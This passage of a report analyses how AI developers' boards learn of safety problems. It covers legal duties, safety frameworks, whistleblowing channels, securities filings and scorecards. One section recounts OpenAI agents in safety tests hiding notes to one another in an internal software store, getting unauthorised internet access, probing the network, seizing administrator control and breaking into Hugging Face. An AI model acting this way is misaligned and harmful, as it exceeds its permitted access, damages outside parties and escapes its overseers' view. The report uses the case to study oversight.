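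The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that the board had not discovered a dangerous model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Altman had misinformed directors. A board that catches its chief executive giving wrong answers about safety procedures may lose trust in him without believing that any product is unsafe. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale assessed the particular incidents.

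The outside directors got some of their information from Ilya Sutskever's memo on Altman. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not checked some of its claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. Directors with regular access to senior staff could have asked those people months earlier and with less secrecy.

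### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The table lists the earlier signs given in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last two columns show the chance that each sign would have reached directors in a regular report before 11 July, if managers had included it.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | Days before the break-in | Quarterly report | Monthly report |
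| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access | 46 | 51% | 100% |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network | 14 | 16% | 47% |
| 5 July | Agents in administrator-level control of an internal software store | 6 | 7% | 20% |

The agents created the message board themselves. OpenAI let them download software packages from an internal store, and they used the store to leave notes for one another. An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders responsible for handling the 5 July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Because the warning had not reached senior managers, directors had little chance of hearing it from them.

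Staff repaired the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on that model. If leadership followed its usual practice, it briefed the SSC on Sol's safety evaluations shortly before the release. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee that agents in a safety evaluation had just taken over an internal system.

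The date the SSC first heard about the breach doesn't seem to be public either. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on its new controls. A spokesperson then told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the review (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

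The committee therefore probably knew by 21 July. If it first heard that day, it heard two days after the alert and 56 days after the first sign in May. A company that measured only from the alert would conclude that its reporting to the board had worked well.

In an earlier security incident, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and executives told employees and the board that April but not the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*. Agents leaving each other notes in a software store did not look like a matter for the board, at least in May, whereas a break-in by an outside hacker is easy to recognize as one.

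OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even in July it at first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A rule requiring notice of "serious misalignment" would have depended on a diagnosis that nobody had made at that stage.

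Triggers work better if they describe something staff can observe. If OpenAI had required notice to the SSC within three days whenever an unreleased model got internet access without permission, the committee would have heard by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. It might still have accepted an assurance that the problem was minor, but it would have had time to ask for a second opinion.

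OpenAI's new procedures focus on engineers, and the published outline gives no deadline for telling the SSC. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also writing severity levels for misaligned behavior and clearer rules on who may stop or restart work.

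### The legal minimum in Delaware

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting or control system. They also breach it if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, as Bafus and colleagues explain, but carelessness alone is not a breach.

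Courts dismissed nearly all such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The defendants included directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed on these alleged facts:

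- The board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it.
- Managers had no regular process for bringing food-safety reports to the board.
- Managers had received warnings in the years before the deaths, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors heard of them.
- Directors had heard some favorable news about food safety from managers, who left out reports that gave a very different picture.

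Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. According to the stockholders' complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, and the full board did not discuss safety regularly. Employees' safety complaints had no reliable way to reach directors. After the first crash, directors largely accepted management's assurances and treated the crash as a public relations problem, and the plane kept flying. The judge let the main claims against the directors proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers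 paid.

Both courts decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that the directors were liable. But the cases give AI developers' directors a strong reason to put catastrophic risks on the board's regular agenda, since those risks are arguably as central to Anthropic or OpenAI as listeria is to an ice cream maker. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court also held that senior officers must report serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board.

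A board can satisfy the duty while learning very little. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack. Stockholders alleged that the full board had gone 26 months without a report on cybersecurity. The judge thought poorly of this, but a committee was responsible for the subject, and weak reporting by itself did not prove bad faith. The directors of an AI developer whose safety committee met twice a year might well defeat a similar claim.

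Courts are also more receptive to lawsuits against directors when the company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad business risk. Until recently, releasing a dangerous model broke few laws. California now requires large AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so directors who ignore breaches of a framework may be easier to sue.

Stockholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages compensate the company. In terms of the earlier delay model, a successful suit recovers part of V, the company's lost value, and none of H, the harm to everyone else. The rule is also Delaware law, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has been a Texas corporation since 2024.

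Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. The lack of such a committee was one of the failings in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. Congress or a state legislature would also have to specify what management must send the committee. Otherwise, the committee could meet regularly and hear only good news.

### What developers promise to report

Developers make further promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic made its most detailed one in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would share certain decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They would also send the underlying report on the model's capabilities and any internal or outside feedback. The officer would "regularly" update the board on substantial breaches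 of the policy.

Sending directors the underlying report and the feedback matters more than sending them the decision, because they can then see whether anyone disagreed. A promise to send updates "regularly" is weak, since an annual update would satisfy it. In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Directors who relied on these reports alone would learn of a new development 45 to 90 days late on average, though they presumably see drafts.

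OpenAI's promises have become looser in one respect. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, said that the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, so directors did not have to ask for them and executives could not hold them back for editing. Under the April 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports and information from leadership. That right is broad, but directors have to know enough to use it, and nobody on a committee would have asked in June 2026 for a report on agents' notes in a software store.

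Google DeepMind's and Meta's February 2025 frameworks do not promise regular reports to the boards of Alphabet and Meta. The boards may well receive such reports anyway, but a company can end a private practice more easily than it can break a public promise, and a director who stopped getting reports would have no written commitment to cite.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no deadline for telling the developer's board, so state officials could learn of an incident before directors do. A developer could easily prevent this by copying its board on every notice to the state.

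### Whistleblowers who can reach directors

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the reporters' summary, cited in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. It is not clear whether any director heard of the emails.

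Employees in this position need a way to bypass the executives who turned them down. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored AI developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. The table shows the four items most relevant to boards and the overall averages.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
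| Impartial recipient, ideally attached to the board | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to an independent body or board committee | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Anthropic has the best average score of the five but scores zero on the channel for reports about executives. This matters a good deal because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether most models are safe enough, and an employee with a complaint about either needs to reach someone whom neither of them manages.

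Anthropic may have such a channel despite the zero, because the institute gives 0 whenever it finds no information. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a way to escalate complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director. It may have dropped that promise or left it out of the separate whistleblowing document that the institute graded. Or the institute may have wanted a channel that covered other executives too. Anthropic could settle the question by naming a director who receives such complaints.

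Meta's score of zero is also hard to interpret. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee of a US listed company must have a procedure for handling employees' anonymous complaints about accounting. Meta must therefore have a route to a board committee for at least some complaints, and Anthropic has needed one since it listed in November 2026. Meta's main whistleblower policy is not public, which may explain the score. But its planned procedure for AI risks would send reports to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, all of whom are within management.

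California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. A report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing does not have to be shared with that person, but the other directors should still see it.

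With quarterly summaries, complaints take about 45 days on average to reach the board, so this channel is better suited to exposing a pattern of ignored warnings than to stopping a particular release. The company also writes the responses, though directors can compare them with the original complaints.

OpenAI scored 10 for its channel for reports about executives, but that did not guarantee that the two employees' warnings would get past the executives. The employees may not have known about the channel, or may have thought that an argument over test monitoring did not count as misconduct. They may also have feared for their careers. The institute gave every developer 0 both for checking for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation and for measuring how well its reporting system works. A director would probably learn more from staff by meeting a few safety researchers every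 month, without their managers, than by waiting for a formal complaint.

### Can directors be told too much?

Executives often object that more reports would make the important ones easier to miss, and the objection is reasonable. Suppose a company sends directors 50 incident notices a year, one of which is serious, and directors have time to study ten. If they cannot tell from the titles which one is serious, they have a 20% chance of studying it. If somebody first narrows the 50 notices to ten and has an 80% chance of keeping the serious one, the directors' chance of studying it rises to 80%.

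The example shows that filtering helps directors, but it matters who does it. An executive who wants the next release to go ahead might include the serious notice only 40% of the time, though that is still better than sending all 50 notices. Someone who works for the committee, and whose pay and promotion do not depend on management, should do better. A few full-time staff would cost a company like OpenAI almost nothing compared with a single delayed model. Bafus and colleagues suggest that directors use AI tools to find gaps in board papers and check management's claims against outside data. This would save time, but a tool that reads only the board papers cannot find an incident that management left out.

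Lawyers also object that written warnings create legal exposure. If a director reads a warning and ignores it, stockholders can use that as evidence of bad faith. Staff who expect their emails to appear in court may write less frankly, or brief directors by phone and leave no record. Bafus and colleagues warn that even notes from an AI transcription tool could end up with the other side in a lawsuit.

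This legal risk is a reason to write carefully, and perhaps to involve a lawyer while an incident is still unfolding, but it is a poor reason to keep directors uninformed. The Blue Bell and Boeing directors got into trouble partly because their records contained so little about safety. The risk falls mainly on directors who read a warning and do nothing, since courts are usually generous to those who question the people responsible and then make a reasonable decision, even if it turns out badly.

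An urgent notice can also be short. It could state what happened, when staff first noticed, what they have stopped, and whether anyone involved thinks the response is inadequate. A notice about the events of late May 2026 would have taken about half a page.

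## The documents that reveal these features

Outsiders cannot attend board meetings, so they have to learn about directors' stakes, powers and information from documents. How far they can trust a document depends partly on what the company risks by getting it wrong. Suppose Anthropic falsely claimed that its board reviewed every major model. The claim would probably cause only embarrassment if it appeared in a blog post. It could bring a fine of up to $1 million in California if it appeared in a safety framework, and lawsuits from people who had bought the shares if it appeared in a prospectus.

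The table lists documents roughly from least to most binding, with the two kinds that come from legal disputes at the end.

| Document | Who checks it | Penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blog post | Nobody before publication | Usually none, unless it defrauds investors or customers |
| Safety framework | California's attorney general, after publication | Up to $1 million per violation |
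| Certificate of incorporation | The state, for form only | Perjury, for whoever signs it |
| Nonprofit tax return (Form 990) | The tax authority, which audits few of them | Perjury; modest fines for omissions |
| Proxy statement and annual report | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at least every three years | Lawsuits and SEC fines; prison for knowingly certifying a false annual report |
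| Prospectus | SEC staff before the sale, plus auditors and the banks' lawyers | Liability to buyers even for honest mistakes; prison for deliberate lies |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | A lawsuit by the state |
| Court testimony and exhibits | The other side's lawyers | Perjury, for witnesses |

Heavy penalties make statements more reliable, but they also encourage lawyers to remove anything the rules don't require. An accurate prospectus can therefore leave out what a reader most wants to know about the board.

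### Blog posts and safety frameworks

No rule specifies what a company must include in a blog post about its board. For years, outsiders learned about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly from such material. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* listed only three public sources on it: Anthropic's own post, an account by the outside lawyers who had drafted the arrangement, and an article in Vox.

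Companies can also leave out important facts without writing anything false. When Anthropic announced that Christopher Liddell was joining its board, it did not say who had chosen him. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out that it must have been the Trust, because every other kind of seat was already filled.

Safety frameworks used to be no more binding than blog posts. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them, because a developer can't break a promise it never made, such as one to send its board monthly reports.

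### Certificates and tax returns

A company's certificate of incorporation sets out its classes of stock and what each can vote on. Anyone can buy a Delaware company's certificate from the state. The certificate is strong evidence about powers because a court can cancel an action that violates it. It doesn't cover how many shares a director owns or, usually, what directors must know.

Anthropic's certificate was an exception on the last point. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then ask its directors to intervene.

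On 7 October 2026, Anthropic's board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Under the certificate, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter if the board had split along those lines over delaying a model. Reports on the prospectus name only six directors, so the seat was probably still empty when Anthropic filed it. NDTV Profit describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorised seats", which is accurate but easy to misread as a majority of the people voting.

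The certificate also referred to agreements that outsiders could not read. One was a Voting Agreement involving the Trust, which might have restricted the Trust's choice of directors.

US nonprofits file a tax return called Form 990, which the public can inspect. OpenAI's nonprofit must use it to report what it pays each director, how many directors are independent, and whether any have family or business ties with one another. It must also report certain transactions with insiders. It has to state whether the board keeps minutes, but the form doesn't require their contents.

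A Form 990 can give a misleading picture of a director's finances. OpenAI's return for 2023 put Sam Altman's pay at about $76,000, far less than the value of his outside investments, which the form doesn't cover. Information can also come out late, because a nonprofit with an extension has until mid-November to file for the previous calendar year. A payment made in January can therefore stay private for more than 22 months.

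### Prospectuses and later filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. The company cannot sell any shares until the registration becomes effective, according to The Paypers. SEC staff normally read drafts and send questions before then. They check whether the disclosure is complete and consistent, not whether the company is safe or well run. They even review founders' personal letters, according to *A Letter From Our Founder*, part of the law firm Cooley's drafting guide.

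Prospectus rules are most exact about directors' stakes. According to Cooley's *Principal Stockholders*, the ownership table must cover every director, the top executives whose pay the company discloses, and anyone known to own more than 5% of the stock. The company must also describe most deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. This rule covers purchases like the one by Vas Narasimhan's family company.

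The ownership table measures control of shares more than the profit from them. A person "beneficially owns" shares that they can vote or sell, or could acquire within 60 days. Amodei's count therefore includes shares that belong to charities but that he can vote. The two irrevocable proxies that give him those votes are among the documents attached to the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Stock that a director will receive in two years does not count, although a fall in the price would hurt them just as much. A director's count also excludes fund shares that the director disclaims, as Yasmin Razavi does with Spark Capital's.

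To disclose the board's powers, the company must describe each class of stock and attach its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. The form does not require the company to disclose which reports directors receive or how quickly they hear about an incident.

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of stock, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the discovery of a false statement left the shares 10% below the offer price, buyers might claim about $8.1 billion, roughly 8,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The company would be liable even for an innocent mistake. To avoid liability, directors would have to show that they had investigated properly.

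This liability protects investors, so it covers only what matters to them. In the delay model, a company must disclose threats to its own value, V. It must disclose the harm to everyone else, H, only when that harm could also affect V, for instance through lawsuits or bans. A prospectus can therefore describe exactly who owns the company but say little of use about what its products might do. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus falls short in this way, because the company plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

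Once its shares are listed, a company has to keep reporting:

- Directors and senior executives must report most trades in its stock within two business days.
- The company must announce a director's departure within four business days. If the director left over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, it must also describe the disagreement.
- Each year it files an annual report, and normally a proxy statement before stockholders vote. The proxy statement updates the ownership figures, gives the number of board meetings and names any director who missed more than a quarter of their meetings.

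The second of these could matter a great deal for safety. Kreps announced his resignation from Anthropic's board on LinkedIn, and loops could only presume that the reason was a conflict of interest. If a director resigned today because management had ignored a warning about a model, Anthropic would have to disclose the dispute, but it would not have to disclose a dispute if the director stayed.

A proxy statement must also describe the board's role in overseeing risk, but a few general paragraphs are enough to meet this requirement. Companies must report how often their audit, compensation and nominating committees met, but no such rule covers a safety committee. Alphabet and Meta have filed proxy statements for years, so outsiders can track their directors' holdings from year to year, but they have far less evidence about what those directors hear about AI risks. Anthropic will likely file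 its first proxy statement in 2027.

### Anthropic before and after 26 October

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The public could not read the filing until 26 October, 147 days later. Reuters saw a copy in September and reported the founders' planned voting control, according to The Straits Times. But on 22 October the Wall Street Journal still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

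Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November, and trading began on 19 November. Outsiders had 24 days to study more than 330 pages and 33 attached documents, called exhibits, before the first trade.

| | Public on 7 October 2026 | Public after the October filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects each director | Yes, from the certificate | Yes, with the founders' new control of three seats |
| Directors' shares and pay | No | Yes |
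| The Trust's governing agreement | No | Yes, as an exhibit |
| The founders' agreement on joint voting | No | Yes, as an exhibit |
| The investors' rights agreement | No | Yes, as an exhibit |
| Members of the safety and risk committee | No | Yes |
| That committee's charter | No | Not among the exhibits that Rijo lists |
| Reports to directors, and board minutes | No | No |

The Trust's agreement was probably the most important addition. Critics had asked for it since 2024, and loops had argued that Anthropic should publish it without waiting for the offering. Readers can now check the agreement itself, rather than a summary, to see who may overrule the trustees. The Voting Agreement is not on Rijo's list under that name, but a stockholders' agreement on the list may have replaced it.

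Rijo's list covers 32 of the 33 exhibits, and none of those 32 is a committee charter. That is normal, since companies usually put charters on their websites. Nasdaq requires written charters for the audit and compensation committees, but Anthropic may not need one for its safety and risk committee. A charter for that committee could show whether it can demand test results, hire its own experts or meet staff without executives present.

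Companies may also redact parts of the contracts they file if they treat the information as confidential and consider it immaterial to investors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted. A director deciding whether to delay a model would want to know whether a quarter's lost sales could put that money at risk. Directors can presumably find out, but outsiders can't, which makes it hard for them to judge how much pressure the directors are under.

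The filing also leaves out the board's history, and there is no public record of how often the safety and risk committee meets, how soon it hears about incidents, or whether any director has voted against a release.

### Controlled-company status

Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. It may then skip three of the exchange's usual requirements:

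- a majority of independent directors on the board
- a compensation committee made up only of independent directors
- independent directors' control over the choice of board nominees

Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. KSL reports that Anthropic uses the last exemption to let Daniela Amodei sit on the nominating committee. The ordinary rule would bar her because she is the company's president.

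The usual reason for these exemptions is that a majority owner can choose the directors anyway and loses the most if they do a bad job. Meta and SpaceX meet the definition through founders with large holdings. The argument fits Anthropic less well because its controller is a trust with no money in the company, while the exemption benefits an executive with a very large stake in it.

Controlled companies get no relief from the SEC's disclosure rules. Anthropic must still report its directors' holdings and tell investors which exemptions it uses.

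### OpenAI without a public prospectus

OpenAI filed its own confidential paperwork, which only regulators can read, on 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* quotes the company as saying there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed the listing until 2027. A company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so OpenAI could keep directors' stakes private until a few weeks before its shares trade.

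For now, the best documents on OpenAI's board come from disputes. The agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are strong evidence about the directors' powers, and about Zico Kolter's right to information, because a state can sue over a breach. They contain no figures for what any director owns. The terms could also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify them if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

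Lawsuits can reveal what directors knew. Witnesses testify under oath, and opposing lawyers look for contradictions. Elon Musk's case produced Ilya Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal and Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee had requested. No routine filing would have included either. But Sutskever testified 23 months after the dismissal, and the lawyers asked about what mattered to Musk's claims. This kind of evidence is available only when a company is sued, and judges can seal exhibits.

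Stockholders of a Delaware company can sometimes inspect board records without waiting for a trial. Section 220 of the state's corporation law covers minutes and papers that directors received for a decision, and it requires a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The stockholders who sued Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors used this right to build their cases. Amendments in 2025 narrowed the right mostly to formal board materials, so an email warning that never reached the directors would be harder to get. The company can also insist on confidentiality, and in that case the public may see the records only if a lawsuit follows.

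Anyone who buys Anthropic stock can now try to use Section 220. Listing also made it easier to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. The plaintiffs must own 2% of the shares in an unlisted public benefit corporation, but in a listed one they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at the offer price.

### What AI laws ask about governance

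SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework covering about ten subjects, including testing, safeguards and the risks of using models internally. Another required subject is the "internal governance practices" that make sure the company follows the rest of the framework.

The law does not require the framework to mention the board. A developer could comply by describing a committee of executives instead. The developer does not have to disclose directors' stakes, their authority to stop a release, or the reports they receive. Nobody has to publish the quarterly whistleblower reports that directors receive under the same law. Developers may also redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security.

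New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach to frameworks, including the requirement to describe internal governance practices. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state. Registration appears to cover a company's larger owners, but not each director's holdings or the information the board receives.

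Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. These could provide some of the missing evidence about what directors are told if auditors compare a developer's promises with its board minutes, for example to check whether incident notices reached directors on time. But an audit against the developer's own framework would not flag late notices if the framework did not promise timely ones. Like the other two state laws, SB 315 is about managing risk and does not require disclosure of what directors own.

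The European Union comes closest to regulating the board itself. Under its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025), developers should assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks to the supervisory side of the board or to another independent body. They can do this by giving the job to a specific board committee. Others in the company must take responsibility for managing the risks, monitor them, and assure the overseers that the process works. Everyone with one of these roles should have enough staff, money and access to information.

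That covers some of a board's powers and some of the information it receives. But the code sets no timetable for reports to directors and does not address their financial stakes. Developers give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so outsiders may never see who has which job. Signing is also optional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

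The act's fines are much larger than California's. They can reach 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they also apply to misleading answers to the regulator. Thezvi quotes figures that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, which makes its maximum fine in 2026 about $138 million. The Tech Portal reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the maximum in 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

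### Voluntary promises about the board

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and public accounts mention neither directors' stakes nor what management must tell the committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee may already satisfy the accord's provision on a board committee.

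The accord could still have some legal effect, because investors can sue a listed company if its annual report falsely states that a board committee oversees AI risk under the accord. A careful company would probably keep any such statement vague.

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, suggests that companies explain what AI information the board receives, how problems reach it, and what thresholds trigger its attention. It also asks whether directors approve risk assessments and how AI outcomes affect executives' performance reviews. A company that answered fully would reveal more about how information reaches its board than any current law requires. The draft's governance questions do not cover directors' financial stakes, perhaps because listed companies already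 disclose these in securities filings.

The draft is meant to help companies use existing reporting standards, so it adds no new duties. It tells them to disclose only material information and warns that readers are unlikely to find long descriptions of internal structures material. This is sensible advice for most companies, because their reports are already too long. But it could give management at an AI developer an excuse not to disclose how warnings reach the board.

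Under the draft, information can be material because it affects investors or because it concerns effects on people, society and the environment. The second kind of materiality would cover H directly. A listed developer that applied it in a public report would have to discuss a model that could do great harm to others, even if the company itself was likely to survive.

### Which document reveals what

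Directors' financial stakes are the best documented of the three features at Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, because securities law requires figures for each director and prompt reports of most trades. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general reveal a good deal about its directors' powers, but the directors' holdings remain mostly private. The information directors receive is the worst documented feature at all five developers. The most detailed evidence about it comes from lawsuits, and outsiders cannot count on those to happen or to cover the right questions.

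| Document | Stakes | Powers | Information flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blog posts and safety frameworks | Rarely | Often, in outline | Some promises of reports |
| Certificate of incorporation | No | Who elects directors and what each class can vote on | Occasionally, a right to advance notice |
| Form 990 | Pay and some deals with insiders | Little | Whether the board keeps minutes |
| Prospectus | Each director's shares, options and pay | Yes, often with the underlying agreements | Little beyond the names of committees |
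| Proxy statement and other filings after listing | Yes, with most trades reported in two business days | Yes | Number of meetings, poor attendance and a general account of risk oversight |
| Agreements with attorneys general | No figures | Yes, in detail for safety decisions | Some rights to attend meetings and receive documents |
| Court testimony and exhibits | Sometimes | How directors used their powers in a particular dispute | Sometimes in detail, often years later |

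## How scorecards rate boards

Scorecards are useful because few people will read a prospectus and an attorney general's memorandum to find out whether a board could stop a dangerous release. A scorecard's maker chooses a list of items, gathers evidence on each company, scores the items, and combines the scores using weights. The weights can matter as much as the scores, because a company with a weak board can still earn a good total if few of the points depend on the board.

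Three scorecards rate AI developers: AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For ordinary listed companies, the nearest equivalents are ISS, Glass Lewis and EY's counts of what boards disclose.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in 2024, launched AI Lab Watch in the spring of that year and ran it alone, without funding. He listed actions that developers could take to make AI safer, grouped them into categories, and judged from public information how far each company had taken them. He weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how much signal it provides (AI Lab Watch, 2025). Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

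The 2024 version had an internal governance category, whose board items covered all three conditions for stopping something dangerous: directors' financial interest in the company, the board's powers beyond appointing the chief executive, and whether directors regularly received information. The exact wording is hard to recover because copies of the scorecard from 2025 no longer include the category. The wording would matter in borderline cases. For example, a rule that directors must own no shares would fail both Reed Hastings and Dario Amodei, though Amodei's stake is about 25,000 times as large.

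About half of the category's points seem to have been for whistleblowing policies and for avoiding non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticizing a company. The remaining points covered the board and other items, such as the company's legal form. The category seems to have offered no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

Stein-Perlman had little evidence on boards. In late April 2024 he sent questions to several developers, and a week later he published most of them in *Questions for labs* (2024). He asked who sat on Anthropic's board, what formal powers its investors had, and who held its shares. He asked Google DeepMind what powers its internal safety councils had, and whether Google could do whatever it wanted with DeepMind. He got almost no replies. One person wrote back in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. An Anthropic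 employee later sent corrections, and Anthropic's overall score rose from 45 to 48.

A rater who doesn't know who owns a company's shares can hardly score its directors' financial interests with any precision. Raters also have to decide how to score a company that has published nothing. If they give it a zero, readers can't tell it from a company whose directors do have a conflict. But assuming there is no conflict gives companies a reason to publish nothing.

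By July 2025 the scorecard had seven categories, and none covered internal governance. Abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust that month would not have directly lowered Anthropic's score. Stein-Perlman may have dropped the governance category because public information about boards wasn't informative enough. The largest categories were risk assessment, with 27% of the weight, and preventing models from scheming against their developers, with 21%. Anthropic scored 27% overall, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%.

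Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, a month before OpenAI's restructuring. Anyone who revived the 2024 board items now would have much better evidence on directors' financial stakes and boards' powers, but not much more on the information boards regularly receive.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores the text of developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapted the criteria from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With every score, they publish supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check it.

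The criteria cover identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risks. Two of the governance criteria directly concern the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives SaferAI's scores and weights from July 2025, and the table shows how much of a developer's total score depends on each criterion.

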